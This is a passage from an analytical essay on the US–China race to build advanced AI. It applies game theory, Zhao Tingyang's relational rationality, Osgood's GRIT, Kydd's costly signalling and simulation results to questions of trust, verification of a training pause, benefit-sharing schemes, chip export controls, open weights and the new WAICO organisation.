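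Selfish labs, however, could keep up the same custom of warning each other if each expected to need a warning later. Near the end of a race, a selfish lab that no longer expected to need its rival would stop giving warnings, while a lab that put avoiding harm first would continue.

### Harm first

The clearest test is how each theory treats a party that can never retaliate, such as the follower in an AI race after its rival has gained a permanent lead. A patient egoist need not fear retaliation from the follower, and a constrained maximiser may have nothing to gain from cooperating with it. A team reasoner spares the follower only if the follower is on the team. A Kantian asks what everyone should do, but the leader and follower are now so unequal that the answer depends on what counts as doing the same thing. Relational rationality puts avoiding harm first regardless of the follower's strength,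 and self-interest doesn't reproduce that fixed priority.

Zhao's argument doesn't justify restraint by the stronger party either. He gives mutual safety priority because each party needs to survive among others who can retaliate, and he agreed with Gosepath that a party strong enough to dominate might rationally do so. To require restraint from such a party, he would need a moral premise, such as that the follower's safety matters in itself. Yet he told Celikates that his principles are political and fully independent of ethical demands.

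Self-interest offers a limited argument for a fixed order of priorities. Each calculation of whether cooperation is in a racer's interest depends on something the racer has to guess, such as its chance of winning permanently or how well it can read its rival. People who badly want to win will tend to make guesses that favor racing. A government that had decided in advance to put avoiding harm first would be less likely to talk itself into racing, but if it became certain that racing would benefit it, it would have no selfish reason to keep the rule.

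Zhao also told Pfannkuche that under relational rationality each person's happiness depends on their relationships. If that describes what people want, the payoffs in the tables were wrong. A lab that cared about its relationship with its rival wouldn't get a payoff of 5 from beating it. Ordinary self-interest with corrected payoffs might then be enough, as Pfannkuche suspected.

Zhao's point is stronger as a claim about what people *ought* to want. He can then say that sole ownership of superintelligence isn't worth a 5, even to someone who longs for it. Game theory can't show that an official is wrong to value victory at 5, even if that is a terrible mistake. As Gold and Colman explain, it is a theory of how people can best achieve their ends, and it takes those ends as given.

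## Trust and verification between rivals who cannot be sure of each other

Even if officials in Washington and Beijing came to value safety above victory, each side would still have to find out whether the other had. Luise Müller raised this problem with Zhao in Berlin. She said that cooperation guided by relational rationality and Confucian improvement could bring good results, but only if everyone else followed the same strategy. She asked how such cooperation would begin and what would keep it stable. A central power could punish anyone who refused, or people might be altruistic enough to cooperate anyway. Cooperation might also develop gradually without a central power or altruism.

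Zhao and colleagues record Zhao Tingyang as saying that stable rules come either from old customs or from a powerful authority. He distrusts authority because it can become a dictatorship, but he doesn't think the public is much safer, since rulers start out as members of it. He has no more faith in altruists, markets or referendums.

Zhao hopes instead for a world constitution that gives knowledge more votes than opinion. He models it on a scheme that the statesman Jizi proposed to the Zhou dynasty, which never used it. The king, the ministers and the people had one vote each, as did each of two methods of divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, the plan was rejected even if every human voter supported it. If only one was unfavourable, the plan might be acceptable for domestic affairs but not for action abroad. In Zhao's smart democracy, the people keep one vote, and two committees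 of scholars, one from the sciences and one from the humanities, take the two votes that belonged to divination.

Müller wanted to know why a strong state would comply, but Zhao answered a different question, how a world government would decide. Zhao more or less admitted this when he called his "logic of cooperation" a purely theoretical principle, removed from practice, and said that if he were a politician with a good society to build, he would be worried to death.

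### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had a more practical answer in 1962. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT, which he described as an arms race in reverse. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of his rules, which amount to the following procedure:

1. One side announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension. It says what it is about to do and invites the other side to respond in some way.
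2. It makes a small concession that the other side neither demanded nor predicted.
3. It keeps making concessions for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
4. It varies them, so that some concern science, trade or law and others concern weapons.
5. It takes bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.
6. It means what it says throughout, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it didn't.

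Once two tit-for-tat players are both defecting, they will keep defecting forever, but a GRIT player cooperates first and continues for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate. In the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of the procedure in laboratory games and found that people generally cooperated more with a partner who announced cooperative intentions and then acted on them.

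Persistence also makes GRIT risky. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood later expanded his criteria to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well on small matters will do so on large ones, where it has more to gain from cheating.

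### Kennedy in 1963

The most famous apparent case of GRIT began on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The US State Department's *328. Editorial Note* records that he asked Americans to reexamine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that both alliances had "a mutually deep interest in a just and genuine peace". This appeal to mutual interest is close to Zhao's own thinking.

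Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On July 25, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Russia Matters reports that in the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs, and modest troop withdrawals in central Europe.

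The sequence fits Osgood's theory well, but Kennedy may not have been following it. Bidgood found the book listed among Kennedy's papers, which shows that somebody sent it to him. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had also just frightened both leaders badly, so they may have been readier to respond than rivals usually are.

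By autumn the process had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account Clinton St. Quarterly follows, thought it had worked too well. The Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which put Washington under pressure to reciprocate. West Germany objected, hopes were high, and an election year was coming. Neither side had given up anything that would limit its options later, and the treaty left both free to test underground. The episode shows that a friendly gesture can start an exchange of small concessions between frightened rivals, but it is much weaker evidence that such an exchange can extend to the issues they fight over.

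### When a concession reassures

A small concession may fail to reassure because a hostile state would make it too. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A concession that only a trustworthy state would make is called a costly signal.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain Kydd's model with simple payoffs. A trustworthy state has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and an untrustworthy state has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither rival can see which kind of state the other is.

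| What happens | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The two states play the game twice. The first round's payoffs are multiplied by α, so if α is 0.5, half as much is at stake as in the second round. Each state initially believes that the other is trustworthy with probability *t*.

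Suppose that trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones defect, so that everyone's type is clear by the second. A trustworthy state that cooperates gets 2α + 2 over both rounds if its partner is trustworthy, and −α if not. If it plays safe and defects, it gets α from a trustworthy partner and nothing after that. An untrustworthy state can defect at once and get 2α from a trustworthy partner. It can also pretend, by cooperating now and cheating later, which brings α + 2 from a trustworthy partner and −α from an untrustworthy one. Working out when the first kind prefers to cooperate and the second prefers not to pretend gives

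2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*),

with no upper limit once *t* reaches one half.

| Initial trust | Smallest concession that reassures (α) | Largest one a trustworthy state will risk (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd thinks trustworthy states can always find a way to reassure each other, because some concession works at every level of trust above zero. When trust is low, they have to start with a small concession. But at 5% trust, that concession has to be worth between 10% and 11% of the final stake, and no government can measure a concession's value that precisely.

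The AI race has a worse problem, which is a numerical version of Wheeler's objection. Kydd's result depends on the payoffs in the first round having the same proportions as those in the second. Suppose that cheating in the second round would bring an untrustworthy state 5 instead of 2, because its victory would be permanent. At 25% trust, an untrustworthy state would refuse to make a concession only if it were at least 1.25 times the size of the final stake, but a trustworthy state would risk a concession no larger than the stake itself, so no concession can fully separate the two. The rivals could keep testing each other if they could break the last step into many smaller ones, but a racer who expects a sudden intelligence explosion doesn't think that is possible.

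Mikhail Gorbachev's record fits the theory better than Kennedy's. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the Americans to do the same. He continued the pause for about a year and a half while the United States went on testing, much as Osgood advised. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. His army left Afghanistan by February 1989, and later that year he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. Kydd argues that Gorbachev won American trust only through costly signals such as these withdrawals. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would hardly have given up Poland, though he might well have paused nuclear tests.

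Gorbachev also needed to save money, so some of his concessions may have been smaller sacrifices than they seemed. Two years later the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Chinese leaders have long studied its collapse as a warning. A case that American scholars cite as a success of reassurance may therefore look to them like a reason not to try it.

### Suspicion in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions. A computer paired the players at random and told each whether they were trustworthy or untrustworthy, a label that only determined which column of the table set their pay. Players also learned the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had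 done and could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing the partner's type.

Kydd was right about the direction of the effects. When the first-round stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85% of them, but fewer players cooperated. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between.

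Trustworthy pairs still failed most of the time. The model predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, or 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of these pairs failed even at moderate stakes, although neither player wanted to exploit the other.

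In the first round, 43% of trustworthy players defected even when they would have earned more on average by cooperating. In one such case, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and defecting 65. The defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

This is probably the best experimental support for Zhao, although Yoder and Haynes don't discuss his work. Many players were more suspicious than the evidence warranted, and they would have earned more if they had resolved to put reducing hostility first. Officials may judge rivals better than students do, or they may be worse, since a minister who wrongly trusts a rival risks far more than the dollar a student could lose.

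### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the AI race, between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams race to build AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, which covers about two years, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its researchers and computers between projects, some of them secret.

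Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build this AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one strong team cheated. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the final AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

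These 43 results are less independent than they appear, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. The rules also put companies ahead of governments unless the governments act early, and a dice roll determines whether the final AI is safe, which may encourage players to gamble. But most games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many players already worried about its dangers. If they wouldn't wait in a game, knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to make people wait.

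Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war, and convinced them that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments was critical to a good outcome. In the race models, such an agreement would lower the winner's advantage by making defeat less terrible. But the loser would have to believe that the winner would honour it, so the agreement postpones the problem of trust.

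### What Washington and Beijing have to go on

Experts and officials in both China and the United States have warned of extreme risks from AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects their public statements. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic, and witnesses before the US Senate gave similar warnings about losing control of AI. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions the risk of losing control. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are.

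Warnings about AI are also weak evidence of a rival's intentions, because they are easy to issue. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that countries now compete to define the danger. When Americans stress the existential risks of the most advanced models, they present American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. When China calls AI safety a global public good, it challenges Western dominance of the rules. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the warnings can be both sincere and self-serving, which makes them hard for a rival to interpret.

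The official talks have moved slowly. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, and the first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two leaders discussed the use of AI with nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The agreements of autumn 2026, on a channel for incidents and on human involvement in military decisions, are more than either side had before, but even a government intent on winning the race could accept both.

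Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, describes a further obstacle. Xiao, Dong's colleague at Tsinghua, thinks Western governments see trust as something that rules and transparency can gradually build, while China tends to see it as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing could refuse an American offer of inspections because of the same lack of trust that led Washington to propose them.

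Unilateral steps avoid this deadlock because nobody has to agree to them. Xiao's proposal is also modest. It calls for sharing information about accidents and misuse, agreeing on basic safety principles, and keeping communication open in a crisis. These measures would aim to make miscalculation less likely without expecting trust. The proposal resembles the start of GRIT and shares its weakness, since a hostile state could take any of these steps without giving up much.

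In *Beyond Dualism* (2025), Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, sorts dealings over AI by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. He expects even distrustful states to work together on serious risks that they can recognise and test for. Serious risks that are hard to identify lead to racing and confrontation, because neither side can tell what the other is doing or how well it is managing the danger. Loss of control currently looks more like the second kind, so better ways to detect it might do more for cooperation than another declaration.

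### Checking a pause

A pause in training the largest models would be the easiest kind to check. Such training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect the buildings, and inspectors could count the chips and meter the power.

It is harder to establish what the chips are doing, because a data centre uses plenty of power whether it is training models or running them for customers. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, which would expose commercial and military secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips with secure built-in controls, which could show that their owner was keeping to agreed rules without revealing much else. Both sides would have to trust the design, and older chips wouldn't have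 these controls.

Ideas are the hardest thing to verify. During a pause in large training runs, researchers or AI agents could still look for better methods with far fewer chips, so a lab might end the pause well ahead of where it started. Under the missile treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in 1987, inspectors could watch the United States and the Soviet Union destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, but they would have no similar way to confirm that a lab had given up an idea.

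Imperfect checks can still be very useful. In the small model of the race, with C at 1 and W at 0.5, a state would pause only if it was at least 81% sure that its rival would too. If inspectors have a probability *v* of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to restart and catch up, so that an ordinary race follows, the confidence needed falls to 81% × (1 − *v*).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if W = 1 | Confidence needed if W = 0.5 |
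|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 81% |
| 50% | 94% | 40% |
| 75% | 47% | 20% |
| 90% | 19% | 8% |

Verification can therefore make a pause possible between rivals who remain as hostile as ever. If hostility (W) stays at 1, inspectors need at least a 47% chance of catching a cheat before a pause is worth considering. Halving W does as much for the pause as a 57% chance of detection, so less hostile rivals can manage with less reliable inspectors.

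Verification has to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a few weeks of secret work could produce a decisive lead, inspections every six months would be nearly worthless. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they have a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%. A rival that immediately resumed racing after a false alarm would end a pause that both sides had kept.

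### Companies that ask to be slowed down

The AI employees who petitioned the American government in July 2026 seem to have understood that the tools for slowing AI would have to exist before anybody could rely on a pause. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Amodei's November essay proposed American legislation that would require the leading labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), meaning that the companies wanted rules that would suit themselves.

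Kydd's theory helps explain why the plan might not reassure China either. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, so the Americans could lose a good part of their lead by waiting up to 90 days, which is a real concession. But a government determined to dominate China might still order the wait, just to avoid losing control of its own AI. China would therefore learn little about American intentions from the wait, even though it would make everyone safer, and Amodei's support for withholding chips from China gives Beijing a reason to favor the less friendly interpretation.

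Companies are hard to fit into Zhao's theory. In Berlin, Christian Neuhäuser pointed out that Zhao's book criticises the power of technology without mentioning companies, although they make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic entities. He called the company the purest form of an agent built to compete in its own interest. He asked how tianxia could come about if companies resisted it, and whether it would have any room for them. Zhao called this the most interesting of Neuhäuser's questions and admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had done little research on companies. He could only imagine that the future would mix elements of capitalism, socialism and other systems.

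The omission is serious because companies are running the race, and they face a legal obstacle that governments don't. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

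The subscribers have a point, whatever the courts decide. When competitors agree to hold back a product, customers usually pay more for something worse, and a slowdown could protect both the public and the companies' profits. Confucian improvement would raise the same concern, because it requires that customers gain too. GRIT is especially awkward for companies because Osgood wanted the first mover to announce its restraint and invite its rival to respond. American regulators have sometimes treated a public invitation to hold back as an offence even if nobody accepts it. A wait required by law avoids the problem, since each company would be obeying the government and not a deal with its rivals.

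### A motive to seek assurance

Relational rationality alone doesn't provide the assurance that Müller asked about. A government that planned to exploit its rival would announce that it puts reducing hostility first, just as a sincere government can, and a more appealing principle would make the deception easier.

Relational rationality gives rivals a motive to seek assurance, which they often seem to lack. Many of the trustworthy players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment never tested their partners, although testing would have benefited them. Someone has to make the first concession, put up with a rebuff, and let inspectors in. After an ambiguous alarm, a government that puts reducing hostility first would ask for an explanation before it restarted the race. A government can have self-interested reasons to do all of this, especially if it greatly fears losing control of AI. But suspicious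 officials may miscalculate, as the players in the experiment did.

Such a government would still need to show its priorities through actions its rival could check. When Soviet troops left eastern Europe, western governments no longer had to judge Gorbachev's sincerity as precisely, because any Soviet leader would have found it much harder to attack. Similarly, Beijing could rely on an American AI pause without trusting American goodwill, if its inspectors could tell what the computers were doing.

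## AI agreements in which each side gains only if the other does

Inspectors could tell China whether American computers had stopped training AI, but inspections wouldn't give the United States a reason to pause. Whichever country is ahead loses something by pausing, so it will want something in return. If Confucian improvement is used as a rule for designing agreements, neither side should be able to gain from the bargain unless the other does.

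Zhao hasn't drafted an agreement of this kind for AI, but other people have proposed several ways to share the benefits of advanced AI. His principle suggests four questions about each proposal: who gains, what ties one party's gain to another's, whether any party could take its own gain and leave, and whom the deal leaves out.

### A pause and its price

Suppose a leader and a follower are racing to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 40, unless there is a catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. If they race, the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. A pause cuts that risk to 5% but lets the follower catch up, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

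The leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40), or 70.4. The other figures follow in the same way.

| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.4 | 41.6 | 112 |
| Pause | 66.5 | 66.5 | 133 |
| Pause, and the follower pays 14.4 | 80.9 | 52.1 | 133 |

The pause raises the two sides' combined payoff by 21, but the leader loses 3.9 and will refuse unless the other side compensates it. Any payment to the leader between 3.9 and 24.9 leaves both better off than racing, and a payment of 14.4 gives them equal gains. If each side dislikes the other's gain half as much as it values its own, the payment must be between 10.9 and 17.9.

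This is an ordinary side payment, which economists would recommend without Zhao's theory. His rule is slightly stricter than Pareto's, because it rules out a payment of exactly 3.9, which would leave the leader unharmed but no better off. The difference hardly matters when the parties can raise the payment a little.

More important, the link between the two sides' gains has to exist before either side acts. If the leader pauses first, the follower will have caught up by the time payment is due and can save 14.4 by not paying. If the follower pays first, the leader can keep the money and go back to racing. They could divide the pause into ten stages, with the follower paying 1.44 at each, or the follower could deposit the whole sum with a third party. Game theorists also know about instalments and deposits, but Pareto's test doesn't require them because it only compares outcomes. Instalments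 work badly if the leader loses most of its lead in the first stage, because it won't regain that lead when the payments stop.

This deal is awkward because, if American labs lead, China would have to compensate the United States for slowing down, perhaps with secure supplies of the minerals that chipmakers need. Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would instead transfer them from the leader to everyone else.

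These agreements suit a pause that freezes the lead. Suppose the pause still cuts the risk to 5% but raises the leader's chance of winning to 95%. The leader now expects 92.15 and the follower 40.85, which is 0.75 less than the follower would expect from racing, so the leader has to compensate the follower. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who objected to Amodei's plan, seems to have had this kind of pause in mind, while Amodei worries about a pause that shrinks the lead. The two governments can't agree on which side should compensate the other until they agree on what a pause would do to the American lead.

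### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) is the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits. Under it, AI firms would commit to donating, for the benefit of humanity, a significant part of any profits so large that a firm couldn't earn them without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits.

Confucian improvement requires that timing, which also makes signing cheap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm gives up little expected revenue by signing while a windfall remains unlikely. The argument is weaker now that AI does much of the work of building its successors.

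The same paper adds the clause to a race model and finds that firms then compete for a smaller prize. It also includes "donation enmity", the degree to which a firm objects to a rival's donations. This depends on how the money reaches good causes, and a firm might object to the donations almost as much as to the rival's profits.

In the small race model from earlier, two equal states won't keep to a mutual pause when W and C are both 1. If the winner has to give away a fixed share of its prize, it matters a lot where that share goes.

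| Where the share goes | Smallest share that makes a mutual pause stable |
|---|---|
| Causes that neither racer values | 57% |
| Something both value as much as their own money | 40% |
| The losing racer | 24% |

Having the winner pay the loser works best because it makes winning less attractive and losing less frightening. Under the windfall clause, the money goes to humanity in general, which is fairer but does less to slow a race.

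The link also has gaps. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the trigger as annual profits above "a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output". If that fraction were 1%, a company could make several hundred billion dollars a year and owe nothing. A government that used superintelligence to disable its rival's defences might make no profit, so it might never reach the trigger. The firm also keeps its share even if the donations do no good, so its gain doesn't depend on anyone else's.

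Treaties could link the sides' gains more closely by giving a country benefits only while it complies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared AI resources as a reason for countries behind the frontier to join. It cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading countries might also favor sharing, as a way to win more of the world market. This motive is plausible, but a leading country that shares AI to gain customers may lose interest in sharing once it has them.

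### A joint laboratory

If the rivals built advanced AI in one laboratory, none of them could win alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty that would have a joint institution do the most advanced AI research and impose a moratorium on such research everywhere else. The institution would check that its products were safe before releasing them and distribute the benefits equitably among its members.

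On paper, this plan comes closer to Confucian improvement than any other proposal here. It resembles the pooled prisoner's dilemma, in which both players shared whatever either of them earned. However, many countries would join the moratorium, while only a few would take part in the research, to prevent misuse. The rest would give up their own AI programmes for a promise of later benefits. Researchers in the laboratory could take their knowledge of its most valuable methods home, and the host country could seize the building. In each case, one side could gain without the other, and a seizure would be most tempting just when the laboratory was about to succeed.

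A laboratory for safety research would be a less tempting target for theft. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests publishing its safety findings for everyone and letting member states own its other commercial inventions or license them cheaply. Countries could get the safety findings without joining, so the inventions give them a reason to join and pay.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) compares such a project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and warns that it could spread technology with military uses and give leading labs an excuse to do less safety research themselves. Its remedies include careful restrictions on membership, which may be sensible but create outsiders, and tianxia is supposed to have none.

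*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written after scientists from several regions met to compare priorities, holds that rivals should collaborate on certain safety research because no country or organisation benefits from an AI incident. That is clearly true of a catastrophe but less clearly true of a small accident, which might send an American lab's customers to a Chinese one. Rivals therefore have the strongest shared interest in research that helps prevent catastrophes, and collaboration should probably start there.

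### Chips in return for restraint

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for trading technology for restraint. It promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States could offer China a similar bargain, supplying advanced chips to Chinese data centres for as long as inspectors could check how the owners used the chips.

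Chips suit such an agreement better than money because they become outdated. A buyer that wants to keep up needs new ones every few years, so each delivery can depend on whether the buyer has kept to the agreement since the last one. The buyer could still collect a large stock and then expel the inspectors, and the seller could wait until the buyer depended on its chips and then demand more.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its export policy in 2026 without offering this bargain. In January, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, began to review applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. BIS required Chinese buyers to screen their customers and required independent tests of the chips in the United States. It did not require buyers to slow down or make their AI safer.

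Both sides could gain from such sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed in the same period on advanced chips passing through the United States to customers elsewhere. But Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reports David Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the H200. A buyer that fears dependence may not see access to the chips as a gain.

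In November the United States tightened its export controls with a rule covering data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply such a centre once the computing power it rents to these companies passes the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

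The United States means the rule to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this aim and connects it with growing concern about AI's uses in hacking and bioweapon design. If China's victory would be terrible for the United States, denying China chips may be worth more than selling them. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it contradicted what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

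Such a control is close to the opposite of a Confucian improvement, because the United States gains by it only to the extent that China loses. It could still help to produce one, since it gives Washington something to trade. But lifting the control becomes less valuable to China as China learns to make its own chips, which the restrictions encourage. If the United States wants to exchange chips for inspections, it should probably do so while China still wants the chips.

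The two governments may prefer to begin with an issue other than AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who expects them to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. A larger package that includes AI could help by letting one side make a concession on AI in exchange for a concession on something else. It could also let a farm trade dispute undermine AI safety, if either side stopped complying with the whole package whenever it felt cheated over crops.

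### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights seems more generous than any of these bargains, because anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the model without signing an agreement. China's government has supported this since at least 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for open-source AI and for every country to share in the benefits, according to Wasil and Durgin.

Chinese companies have motives besides generosity for releasing open models. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, describes the models as a way to thwart American rivals' hopes of monopoly while the rest of the world benefits for free. He compares this to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" and urges China to win customers in third countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, selling at a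 loss if necessary. Di doesn't speak for the government, though he often talks with its officials.

On his account, users in poorer countries gain cheap AI and China gains influence, but American labs lose sales. That may be good for the world, since no company is entitled to a monopoly, but it isn't a Confucian improvement between the racers. The users' gains aren't tied to China's either, because users keep the model even if China gets nothing for it, and a Chinese company can stop publishing new models whenever it likes.

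Open weights could help more if both sides promised in advance that the winner would publish its model. Losing would then be less frightening, because the loser would soon have the same model. This works if the model is safe in anyone's hands. If it is dangerous, publishing it would still reduce the winner's advantage, but thousands of people could then misuse it, which would put everyone at greater risk than a race between two careful developers.

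### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution around shared gains. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Its aim, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity.

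*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared WAICO's design, as it stood a month before the signing, with 14 other bodies and agreements on AI. It found that Western-led groups tend to admit countries that share certain values and to focus on rights and safety. WAICO was to be open to any sovereign state, with no test of values, and to put development first, a combination no existing organisation had.

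WAICO's open membership is about as close as a real institution has come to Zhao's idea that nobody should be an outsider. Its formal structure was much less developed. Guey and colleagues gave each body one point for each of a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scored one out of five. The July agreement has since supplied a charter and a list of founders. Sceptics had asked who pays and who decides, and the answers will determine whether WAICO's members can hold China to any commitment.

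At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries (Powell, *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*). If the training places went only to WAICO's other founders, each would get about 36 a year, which could matter a good deal to Laos but very little to Indonesia.

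The weather system is a particularly good gift because earlier storm warnings don't make a country a threat to anyone. But China's benefits from these offers don't depend on whether they work. A contract that followed Zhao's rule might pay a Chinese supplier only once local engineers could run a system without the supplier's help.

Warwick Powell, an Australian academic who strongly supports China's approach, thinks American AI offers poorer countries expensive dependence, which he calls "techno-colonialism", while cheap open models let them keep control. In her introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, calls what he recommends a "land and data grab". Both may be partly right, since a ministry in Vientiane can get a useful model at a good price and find ten years later that all its records are in a Chinese system.

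WAICO's main weakness in addressing the AI race is the absence of the United States, whose president rejects global regulation of AI. Americans who favour cooperation have often wanted to start with friendly countries. For example, a Senate bill that Wasil and Durgin describe would have sought common AI standards with "like-minded countries". Two separate groups of countries can each benefit their members while worsening the rivalry between the groups.

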